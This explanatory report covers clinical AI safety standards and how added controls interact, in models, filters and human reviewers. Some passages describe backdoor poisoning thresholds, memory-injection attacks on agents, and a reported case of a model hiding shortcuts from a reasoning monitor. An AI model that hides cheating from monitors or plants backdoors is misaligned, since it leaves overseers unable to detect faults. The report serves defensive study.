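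The standards don't cover every AI system in a hospital. The 2018 revision extended DCB0160 to medical devices, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). But Shahidipour explains that software counts only if it sits within or forms part of a health IT system. Software inside a physical device, such as an insulin pump, isn't covered, and neither is standalone medical software. The sepsis program would therefore be covered as part of the hospital's electronic record system but not as a separate application on its own screen, even though it would serve the same patients and miss the same cases.

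The two standards also carry less legal force than a duty to comply. NHS England explains that the law requires health and care bodies to "have regard to" the current versions, although Shahidipour calls DCB0129 mandatory and NHS buyers routinely check for it. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying Act. A duty to comply with information standards came into force in July 2025, and since February 2026 the law has allowed such a duty to extend to IT providers. NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to use these powers.

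### The 2026 review

NHS England began reviewing both standards in December 2024, as Digital Health reported in *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). In 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. According to NHS England, all of them wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and they found gaps in AI governance, in interactions between complex systems and in arrangements that span several organisations. They also considered current compliance checks insufficient.

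The public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England asked whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all and whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements. It also asked whether the standards should cover organisations' accountability for risks that can transfer across systems, which is the problem in the case of the five unnoticed patients, and whether the guidance should extend to AI.

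Those last two questions were in the part of the questionnaire on guidance and wider support. NHS England expects changes to the requirements to come mainly from a different part, which asked about scope, safety officers and documentation. Respondents could suggest missing requirements there, so new rules on AI or shared accountability are still possible. But if NHS England follows its plan closely, both subjects may end up in guidance, which a supplier can ignore more easily than a requirement. The next step is a report on the responses, with a proposed approach to revising the standards.

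The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a separate body working on the same problem, published its final report on 10 September 2026, the day before the NHS consultation closed (Taylor, 2026, *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*). The UK government has accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations and is introducing monitoring of AI medical devices throughout their life, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*. Respondents to the consultation had only one day to take the report into account, so NHS England will have to reconcile the report and the consultation largely by itself.

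## How a new control can weaken earlier ones in a model and its software

When a system's risk is over its limit, its developer will often add a control, and the new control can change how well the existing ones work. Such a change is a control interaction. Alotaibi and Ahmed's six safeguards interacted in this way and shared blind spots. An interaction can also be helpful, and sometimes a new control mostly repeats what an older one does.

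A defence conflict is a control interaction in which a later control reduces the risk it targets but raises a risk that an earlier control had reduced. Suppose the sepsis developer retrains the program again, this time to raise fewer false alerts. False alerts fall by half, but the program now misses 26 of the 200 patients with sepsis instead of 20. The first retraining had cut misses from 40 to 20, so the second has undone 30% of that gain. If the nurses still find three-quarters of the missed patients, the hospital should expect 1.3 serious harms a year from missed sepsis instead of one. The developer could easily overlook this increase because the new version passes its test for false alerts.

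### Training that overwrites earlier training

Many of a model's behaviours depend on the same weights. Further training adjusts those weights to improve the model's performance on the new examples, which can damage older behaviour unless the developer adds something to protect it.

The damage can reach subjects that the new training examples never mention. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, trained models to stop refusing requests on one topic, as a company might want for a medical chatbot. When they removed refusals on a topic labelled "safety" from Mistral 7B, a small open model, its refusal rate also fell from 96.5% to 39.5% on prompts about bias and from 67% to 10% on prompts about cybersecurity. Adding examples of proper refusals to the training fully restored the cybersecurity rate but raised the bias rate only to 56.5%.

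Mushtaq and colleagues were deliberately removing a control. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested what happens when both training steps are controls, or "defences", as researchers usually call controls built into a model. They used two defences for each of three risks:

| Defence | Target risk | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Harmful answers | Trains the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones |
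| CAT | Harmful answers | Trains the model to stay safe when its input has been manipulated |
| NPO | Leaks of private information | Makes answers containing the information less likely |
| RMU | Leaks of private information | Scrambles the model's internal representation of the information |
| Unbias | Stereotypes | Trains the model to unlearn stereotyped associations |
| Task-vector editing | Stereotypes | Makes a copy of the model more biased, then subtracts the difference from the original |

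Meng and colleagues applied two defences in turn, each against a different risk. Each of the six defences can come before four others, which gives 24 ordered pairs. They tested every pair on six models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, for a total of 144 combinations. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Before applying the defences, the researchers taught the models facts about invented authors so that there would be private information to remove.

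They scored each targeted risk before either defence, after the first, and after both. The safety score is the share of 404 harmful prompts that the model answers harmfully. These were hard cases, because Meng and colleagues kept only prompts that had worked on at least one undefended model. The privacy score measures how much the model can still reproduce of the answers about the authors. The fairness score measures how far the model departs from an even split when choosing between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

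### The relative regression rate

To measure how much protection the second defence undoes, Meng and colleagues define the relative regression rate:

relative regression rate = (risk after both defences − risk after the first) ÷ (risk before either − risk after the first)

All the terms refer to the risk that the first defence targets. A rate of 0 means the first defence's full reduction in risk remains, and a rate of 1 means the risk has returned to its original level. A negative rate means the second defence has reduced that risk further. For the sepsis program retrained to raise fewer false alerts, the rate is (26 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.3.

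The smaller Llama model provides a real case with almost the same rate. Undefended, it gave harmful answers to 65.35% of the prompts. DPO cut this to 46.70%. Meng and colleagues then applied RMU to make the model forget the authors, and the share of harmful answers rose to 52.48%. The relative regression rate is:

(0.5248 − 0.4670) ÷ (0.6535 − 0.4670) = 0.0578 ÷ 0.1865 = 0.310

RMU therefore reversed 31% of DPO's improvement. It also cut the privacy score, its intended target, from 0.70 to 0.07, so a developer who tested only for privacy would have recorded a success.

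Of the 144 ordered pairs, 57 produced a defence conflict:

| Target of the first defence | Ordered pairs | Conflicts | Conflicts that reversed more than a tenth of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 48 | 30 | 20 |
| Safety | 48 | 18 | 10 |
| Privacy | 48 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 144 | 57 | 31 |

Meng and colleagues trained each ordered pair only once, and they warn that the same pair might behave differently in a second run. The table's 40% conflict rate is therefore not a reliable general estimate for such updates. In 19 of the 57 conflicts, the second defence reversed less than 5% of the first one's gain, and some of these conflicts might well disappear if the training were repeated. The ten cases in which it reversed more than half are harder to attribute to chance.

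One method, CAT, also accounts for much of the high count for fairness. It reversed part of the fairness gain in all 12 cases, while the other three defences did so in 18 of 36. Meng and colleagues gave CAT a learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, 200 times that of DPO. Learning rates aren't strictly comparable between methods, but large updates may partly explain the conflicts, and CAT might have caused fewer with smaller updates.

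Privacy gains were the most durable, probably because the later safety and fairness training data doesn't mention the invented authors, so the model can't relearn the facts about them. Real personal data might be harder to keep out of later training, since the same person can appear in many documents.

### Order matters, and so does the model

Reversing the order of the two defences on the smaller Llama model removes the conflict. The relative regression rate is 0.310 with DPO first and −0.058 with RMU first. The negative rate means that DPO slightly improves the privacy that RMU had achieved.

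It is tempting to conclude that the developer should choose the order without a conflict, but the final scores are less clear:

| Order on the smaller Llama model | Relative regression rate | Harmful answers at the end | Privacy score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, then RMU | 0.310 | 52.5% | 0.066 |
| RMU, then DPO | −0.058 | 55.5% | 0.036 |

The model gave fewer harmful answers when DPO came first, even though the controls conflicted in that order and DPO lost 31% of its gain. DPO achieved much less when it came second. A low regression rate shows that an earlier control has kept its gain, but that gain may have been small. To choose between the orders, the developer has to compare the final scores with the limit for each risk. Here, the choice depends on which limit is harder to meet.

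The same two controls, applied in the same order, can also have opposite effects on different models. When Meng and colleagues applied NPO after DPO, NPO reversed 70% of the safety gain on the smaller Gemma model but cut harmful answers further on the larger one, from 26.7% to 14.4%. A developer who moves to a larger model from the same family therefore can't assume that controls that worked together on the old model will do so on the new one.

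### Controls that strengthen or duplicate each other

The second defence reduced the first risk further in 81 of the 144 ordered pairs, though often only slightly. Some of the largest effects, good and bad, came from task-vector editing. These four cases all show the share of harmful answers:

| Model | Defences, in order | Undefended | After the first | After both | Relative regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
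| Larger Qwen | DPO, task-vector editing | 68.1% | 55.3% | 18.7% | −2.864 |
| Larger Qwen | CAT, task-vector editing | 68.1% | 0.6% | 28.7% | 0.417 |
| Smaller Gemma | DPO, Unbias | 56.9% | 40.5% | 53.6% | 0.798 |
| Smaller Llama | DPO, RMU | 65.4% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 0.310 |

On the larger Qwen model, the fairness edit improved safety more than DPO had, but it badly damaged CAT's protection. Both cases used the same model and the same kind of control, and only the earlier safety defence differed.

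The last column can also mislead if it is used to rank conflicts by seriousness. The smaller Gemma model has the highest regression rate of all 144 pairs, at 80%, but its share of harmful answers rose by only 13 percentage points. The larger Qwen model has a rate of 42%, but its share rose by 28 points, from almost none to more than a quarter. CAT had reduced harmful answers so much in the Qwen model that losing 42% of that gain did more damage than losing 80% of the Gemma model's small gain. The rise in points therefore matters more for judging residual risk.

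A second control can also be mostly redundant. On the smaller Llama model, NPO on its own cut the privacy score from 0.70 to 0.07. But CAT, a safety defence, cut it to 0.14 as a side effect, and adding NPO afterwards only lowered it to 0.10. If a developer credits each control with the reduction it achieves alone, they count the same reduction twice.

Helpful side effects can also disappear when conditions change. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) studied a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds training examples with a trigger word so that the model later misclassifies any text containing it. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 67,000 short texts and varied how many were poisoned. They then repeated the training with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence the model but was not designed to stop backdoors.

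| Poisoned examples | Attack success without privacy training | With strict privacy training |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | almost 100% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

The privacy control was an excellent defence against the backdoor when there were 67 poisoned examples but useless when there were 3,367, because so many examples pushed the model in the same direction that limiting the effect of each one hardly mattered. A developer who had tested only the first case could have claimed a large reduction in risk that would disappear if an attacker poisoned more examples. The control also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text by about six percentage points.

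### What may happen inside the model

Meng and colleagues propose that a later defence can move a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text, back towards where they were before the earlier defence. To study safety, they took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, which gives a direction associated with harmful requests. They then shifted the activations along this direction to check that it affected the model's willingness to comply.

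The next step was to find out whether the first defence relied on moving activations along that direction. Meng and colleagues put the activations back to their earlier position along it, leaving everything else alone, and looked for a rise in the risk. Where the risk rose, they took the movement to be part of the protection. They could then measure whether the second defence had continued the movement or opposed it:

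directional compatibility = sum of (a × b) ÷ sum of a²

Here a is the movement in activations that the first defence caused for one example in one layer, and b is the movement that the second caused. If the first defence moved every activation two units and the second moved each one back by one unit, the result is −0.5, because the second undid half the movement. A result of −1 means that it undid all of the movement, and a positive result means that it moved the activations further in the same direction.

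They calculated this for 11 of the ordered pairs. The number was negative in all eight where the earlier protection weakened and positive in the three where it didn't. The reversed pair on the smaller Llama model also fits this pattern, with −1.687 when RMU followed DPO and 0.389 when DPO followed RMU.

The sign of the number fits all 11 cases, but its size does not reliably show how much of the earlier gain is lost. On the smaller Gemma model, NPO undid only about 5% of DPO's movement, yet it reversed 70% of the safety gain. On the larger Qwen model, CAT more than undid NPO's movement but reversed only 4.5% of the privacy gain. Other changes in the model must also matter. Meng and colleagues also selected the 11 cases, and they present the mechanism as one possible cause of a conflict.

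One possible repair based on this mechanism is to add a penalty while training the second defence. The penalty applies only when an activation moves against the change the first defence made, not when it moves in the same direction or an unrelated one. In six conflicts where the second defence had reversed between 4.5% and 70% of the first one's gain, the penalty reduced that share (the relative regression rate) to zero or below in every case. The second defence still kept at least 96.9% of its own gain.

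That is a very good result for a change that takes so little effort, though six selected conflicts are too few to show that it works in general. The developer also needs examples of the earlier risk and the model's activations from before and after the first defence. A company that buys a finished model and fine-tunes it will rarely have a copy from before the supplier's safety training, which it would need to protect that training with this penalty. The tests covered only one earlier defence at a time. Commercial models go through many rounds of training and are often much larger than 8 billion parameters, and there is no evidence yet for the mechanism or the repair at that scale.

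### Filters that cut one another off

Controls outside the model can interfere with one another even if the model's weights stay the same. Many of them filter what passes between parts of a system, so one filter's output becomes the next one's input.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) combined four filters that protect an AI agent's memory. The agent stored facts from long conversations and looked them up later to answer questions. An attacker could plant a false fact there, so one filter searched each message for suspicious phrases, another checked who had sent it, and a third used a language model to assess whether it looked malicious. The fourth, a reranker, used a language model to decide whether to trust each memory the agent retrieved.

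Bhowmik combined the filters by wrapping each one around the next, with the store of memories in the middle. The reranker worked when it was the only filter, because its code was written to connect directly to the store. In the combined system it was connected to another filter, so it couldn't reach the memories and failed on every question. Bhowmik fixed this before the reported tests by having the reranker pass through the other filters to reach the store.

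This fault was easy to notice because the program crashed. If the reranker had returned an empty list instead, the agent would have kept answering questions without its memory. A test with planted memories would then have given a perfect result, because none of them could reach the agent. Only a test with ordinary questions would have exposed the fault.

In an earlier version of the software, if the language model behind a filter still gave no verdict after several attempts, the software treated the message or memory as safe. In one run, 149 server and rate-limit errors led to two of 320 memories passing unchecked. Adding a filter that uses a language model could let more through, because it sends more requests and, if the filters share a service with a usage limit, could use up the capacity that an older filter needs. The newer version stops the run when a check fails. That suits an experiment,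 but in a hospital it could stop sepsis alerts for a whole ward, so the safer response to a failed check depends on what the system does.

Filters can also change the input to later controls. In three of the five conversations, the filter for malicious messages blocked one harmless message out of 150. The memories the agent stored from the rest of the conversation then differed from those of the unfiltered agent. In one case, only 31% of its later answers matched the unfiltered agent's word for word. A developer who tests the reranker on an unfiltered agent's memories is therefore testing it on different memories from those it will receive when the filter is in use.

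Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy from using all four filters together. The conversations contained no attacks and the filters rarely blocked anything, so this is good evidence about how combining the filters affects accuracy on ordinary traffic, but not about how well they protect the agent together.

Data cleaning can cause the same kind of trouble before training begins. Developers often filter unusual records out of training data because an attacker may have planted them. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, cite research showing that such filters can flag too many records from minority groups because those records are less common. If the sepsis developer added such a filter, it could remove the patient records the program needs to close the gap between its 8% and 16% miss rates.

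### Controls that remove evidence

Some controls depend on evidence that another part of the system produces. For example, a monitor might read a model's written reasoning for signs that the model is cheating on a task. If a new control discourages the model from writing about cheating, the monitor will raise fewer alarms whether or not the cheating has stopped.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

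Privacy controls can remove evidence too. If the hospital starts deleting the sepsis program's logs after a day to protect patients' data, nobody will be able to work out a week later why the program missed a patient with sepsis. The deletion makes it harder for the hospital to find and correct faults, even though the program itself is no worse.

A company can watermark its model by training it to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, then check whether a suspected copy gives the same answers. The watermark works in much the same way as a backdoor. Training that limits the influence of individual examples, or that makes a model resist manipulated inputs, can erase it. The company is then better protected against one kind of attack but may no longer be able to prove that somebody stole its model.

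### Predicting which controls will conflict

Researchers described such side effects before Meng and colleagues measured them in language models. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys how a defence against one risk can raise or lower others. For example, training a model to resist manipulated inputs can make it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For a medical model, that could reveal that someone had been a patient.

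The survey proposed two underlying causes: overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data, and memorisation of individual records. A defence may increase, reduce or depend on either one. This explains the lost watermarks well, because a watermark depends on the model memorising a few strange examples, which privacy training is designed to prevent.

The 2024 paper by Duddu and colleagues turned such explanations into a rule that developers can apply without training anything. Developers first check whether two defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training). If they do, the rule predicts a conflict when the later defence changes the whole model or dataset, since that could override the earlier one. If they act at different stages, it predicts a conflict only when the earlier defence, such as a watermark, relies on a weakness that the later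 one removes.

They compared this with a simpler rule that treats defences as conflicting if they act at the same stage and compatible otherwise. They scored both rules by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on conflicting and compatible pairs, so random guessing scores 50%. On eight combinations from earlier research, the new rule scored 90% and the simpler one 40%. On 30 combinations they tested themselves, the scores were 86% and 36%.

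Those tests used small image classifiers, and the rule would probably do much worse on the language models that Meng and colleagues tested. All six of their defences change the weights of an already trained model, so the rule, read literally, would predict a conflict in all 144 ordered pairs. It would be correct for 57 of them. Its predictions also can't differ between the two Gemma models, because they depend only on the defences. The rule is still useful for deciding which pairs to test first, particularly for catching a control that depends on a weakness somebody is about to remove.

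### Layered controls usually still help

Using several controls can still be better than relying on one. In all 144 ordered pairs, the first risk targeted stayed below its undefended level, and in 143 pairs both risks did. Alotaibi and Ahmed's six safeguards also stopped more harmful requests together than any one did alone.

The exception was the smaller Gemma model. Undefended, it gave harmful answers to 57% of the prompts. NPO, the privacy defence, raised this to 81%, and DPO, the safety defence, then lowered it to 61%, so the model gave more harmful answers with both defences than with neither. This doesn't count as a defence conflict, because the privacy gain survived and the relative regression rate was zero. NPO had made the model less safe before DPO was applied.

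A release decision should compare the model's remaining risk with the developer's limit, rather than with the risk of the undefended model. The larger Qwen model gave harmful answers to 68% of the prompts without defences, 0.6% after CAT, and 29% after the fairness edit that followed. Using both controls was clearly better than using none, but if the developer had set a limit of 5%, the model would have met it before the fairness edit and failed it afterwards. A developer who reused the estimate from before the edit would still have put the rate at 0.6%.

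Scoring only the targeted risks can hide further damage. On the smaller Gemma model, Unbias alone raised the share of harmful answers from 57% to 73%. A developer who applied Unbias and then NPO, and checked only fairness and privacy, would see both scores improve but would not know how often the model now gave harmful answers.

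## How a new control changes what human reviewers do

Many AI systems rely on a person's check as a control. Adding another control can change how well the person does that check, even if the two don't interfere technically. For example, the nurses in the sepsis hospital could make the same rounds after the program arrived but examine a patient less closely because no alert had appeared.

The joint miss rate of the program and its reviewers depends on how well the reviewers do on the cases the program gets wrong when they can see its output. A hospital that tested its nurses only before it installed the program hasn't measured this.

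### Relying on the machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Attention is part of the cause. A radiologist reading a mammogram has to choose where to look and when to stop, and an automated verdict already on the screen makes it easier to stop early.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

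| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers planted the errors, so this is strong evidence that wrong suggestions changed the ratings. The size of the effect is less certain, because part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping radiologists, and few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice.

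*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a real commercial tool. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with the tool marking suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median share of these cancers that readers found fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also settled slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times a second with the tool compared with 0.47 unaided.

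The readers' miss rate on these cancers therefore rose from 29% to 61%. Estimating the joint miss rate from their unaided reading would give less than half the true figure. If the sepsis nurses' detection fell by the same proportion, about 12 patients a year would go unnoticed instead of five.

On 14 normal mammograms that the tool wrongly flagged, readers in the same experiment correctly cleared 39% of cases with the tool and 21% without it. This result is harder to explain, because blind trust in the tool would have made them worse. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers' view that readers may dismiss false alarms. But every reader did the unaided round first. If they had become more reluctant to flag anything by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women whatever the tool did.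 Having half the readers start with the tool would have tested this. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience with AI, so the effect may change as they get used to it.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false alarms swayed some readers of brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the AI. Experience may protect better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses, because a false alarm gives the reader something to examine.

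Reviewers can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after either an AI system or another radiologist had marked them, with the choice made at random. The odds that they overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Most of these corrections were of false alarms. The AI or human first reader missed a cancer 52 times, and the reviewers caught only 20 of these misses.

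The extra scepticism also did not make up for the AI's less accurate first readings. Final decisions were correct in 80.8% of readings when the AI went first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, largely because the AI flagged more healthy breasts. It therefore seems unwise to judge a human check by how often the reviewer disagrees with the machine, because reviewers can overturn many errors and still leave more uncorrected if the machine makes more to begin with.

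### Ignoring alerts as they multiply

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts as they receive more of them. One explanation is overload, where people lack the time to separate useful alerts from useless ones. Another is desensitisation, where an alert loses its effect because people have seen it before. Overload calls for fewer useless alerts, while a desensitised user might respond if the alert looked different.

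Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. The median clinician accepted about 19% of them. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year.

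Taken at face value, the 30% figure means that adding a reminder can reduce the total number that clinicians act on. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate would drop to 14% and the total to 0.56. The fourth reminder may still be worthwhile if it concerns something serious, but it would make the other three almost a third less effective, which would be a defence conflict even though all the software worked as designed.

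The 30% is an association across clinicians, though, not an experimental result. Clinicians who got more reminders also tended to have sicker patients. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for illness, but a doctor whose patient has chest pain may have good reason to ignore a vaccine reminder. Rejecting an alert is often the right decision, so a low acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean poor care.

Some of Ancker and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of alert fatigue. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. They also cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. But they cite another study in which responses to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Overload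 from useless alerts has better support here than desensitisation, but neither explanation is settled.

The evidence closest to the sepsis program concerns wearable monitors on hospital wards. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of nursing research, 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerts reported mainly negative effects, 14 reported positive effects and four were mixed. Some staff ignored alarms or deliberately switched them off. These counts don't measure how much harm followed, but a nurse who switches off an alarm removes a control that the risk file probably still lists.

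### Losing skill through disuse

A reviewer who leaves most of the detection to a machine may get worse at detecting things alone. This matters when the machine fails or is off, or when the reviewer is supposed to catch what it misses.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. The doctors then used the AI on some days and not on others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, a fall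 of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study compares colonoscopies before and after the AI was introduced, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways, and the doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study lacks withdrawal times, which record how long doctors spend examining the bowel as they pull the camera out. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the doctors had lost skill or were hurrying.

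When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the old rate of 28.4%, although chance could explain that difference. A good detection tool should have made up for much of any lost skill, so this shortfall suggests that the patients or the workload explain part of the fall. Three months also seems a short time to forget a skill that each doctor had practised on more than 2,000 patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI, which would be easier to reverse than forgetting.

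A Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies that found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

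| Study and doctors | Before AI | Later, without AI | When the later colonoscopies took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | While the doctors used AI on other days |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After the AI had gone |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After the AI had gone |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is removed. That is possible, but their trial can't rule out a real loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The order of the phases was also fixed, so improvement with practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

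*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline in colonoscopies done without AI, using 4,712 matched patients at one centre over three years. The same difficulty applies, because doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, but it studied only six doctors. On this evidence, a hospital should treat loss of skill as a risk to measure, not as an established effect of using AI.

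### Taking more risk because a safeguard is present

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard seems to make doing so safer. It only requires people to believe that the machine will catch their mistakes, whereas automation bias requires the machine to give a verdict. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors became worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected computer support.

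Partially automated cars are a more familiar case. They steer and control their own speed but still need a driver to watch the road, so manufacturers add a monitor that warns drivers who seem inattentive. If a monitor treats any movement of the wheel as a sign of attention, a driver could learn to nudge the wheel whenever a warning appears and spend the rest of the journey looking at a phone, relying on the monitor to warn them in time.

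The monitor's log would show a driver who responds quickly to every warning, but counting those responses as attention in a safety file would overstate the protection. Reviewers also couldn't tell from the log whether the monitor had made the driver take more risk, since people may look away simply because the car is steering itself. To separate the monitor's effect from the effect of automated steering, researchers would have to compare drivers who have the monitor with similar drivers who don't.

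Organisations can compensate for a safeguard too. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a UK government guide, includes a scenario in which a manager cuts staff because the team now has AI assistants, leaving the remaining staff to supervise the AI on top of their other work. The scenario is invented, but a hospital could plausibly stretch the nurses' rounds from every four hours to every eight because the sepsis program is monitoring patients. This would weaken the control even if each nurse were as careful as before. Of the four effects, risk compensation has the thinnest evidence for AI systems, partly because studies of how people read scans rarely cover staffing decisions.

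### Is the added control still worth having?

One objection is that these effects are small beside the benefit of the new control, for which there is good evidence. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women, one radiologist working with AI found 4% more breast cancers than two radiologists. The benefit might have been larger if the radiologists had trusted the AI more. DOTmed reports that they called back for more tests 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist.

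Reviewers can perform better while looking at less of an image. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025) found that radiologists using AI looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, yet detected cancer more accurately overall. They spent more of their time on suspicious areas. Their sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, although chance could explain that increase.

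Narrower attention helps when the AI points to the right place and harms when it doesn't, so the net effect depends on how often the AI misses. Suppose readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers an AI misses, as the NHS readers did. If the AI misses 10% of all cancers, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points, which a gain of about 3.6 points on the other 90% would offset. In the NHS test set, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%). At that rate, the overall loss is about 11 points, and readers would have to gain about 17 points on the rest to offset it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the set, so the 10% calculation is probably closer to ordinary screening.

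Budzyń and colleagues question whether AI helps as much as colonoscopy trials suggest. In their own centres, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both rates were lower than before the centres introduced AI. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate the benefit. Zhou thinks this argument is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

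The objection is mostly right about whether to add the control. A trial like ScreenTrustCAD measures radiologists and AI working together, so its result already includes any effect the AI had on the radiologists' reading. But that result doesn't justify estimating residual risk by combining the AI's miss rate with the reviewers' unaided miss rate, so a hospital can make the right decision to install a system and still misjudge the remaining risk.

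### Designs that protect the human check

The most popular proposal is to record the reviewer's verdict before showing the AI's. An experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, tested both orders. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed a wrong one in 36.1% of cases. When they gave their own rating first, they abandoned a correct one for the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases. With only six readers, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that recording a verdict first does little to stop reviewers from changing it.

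The early verdict is still worth recording because a hospital can compare it with the final one and count how often the AI led a reviewer to abandon a correct answer or fix a wrong one. The record should include the planned action as well as the finding. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, the trainees still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases where they put the scan in the correct category despite a wrong AI estimate.

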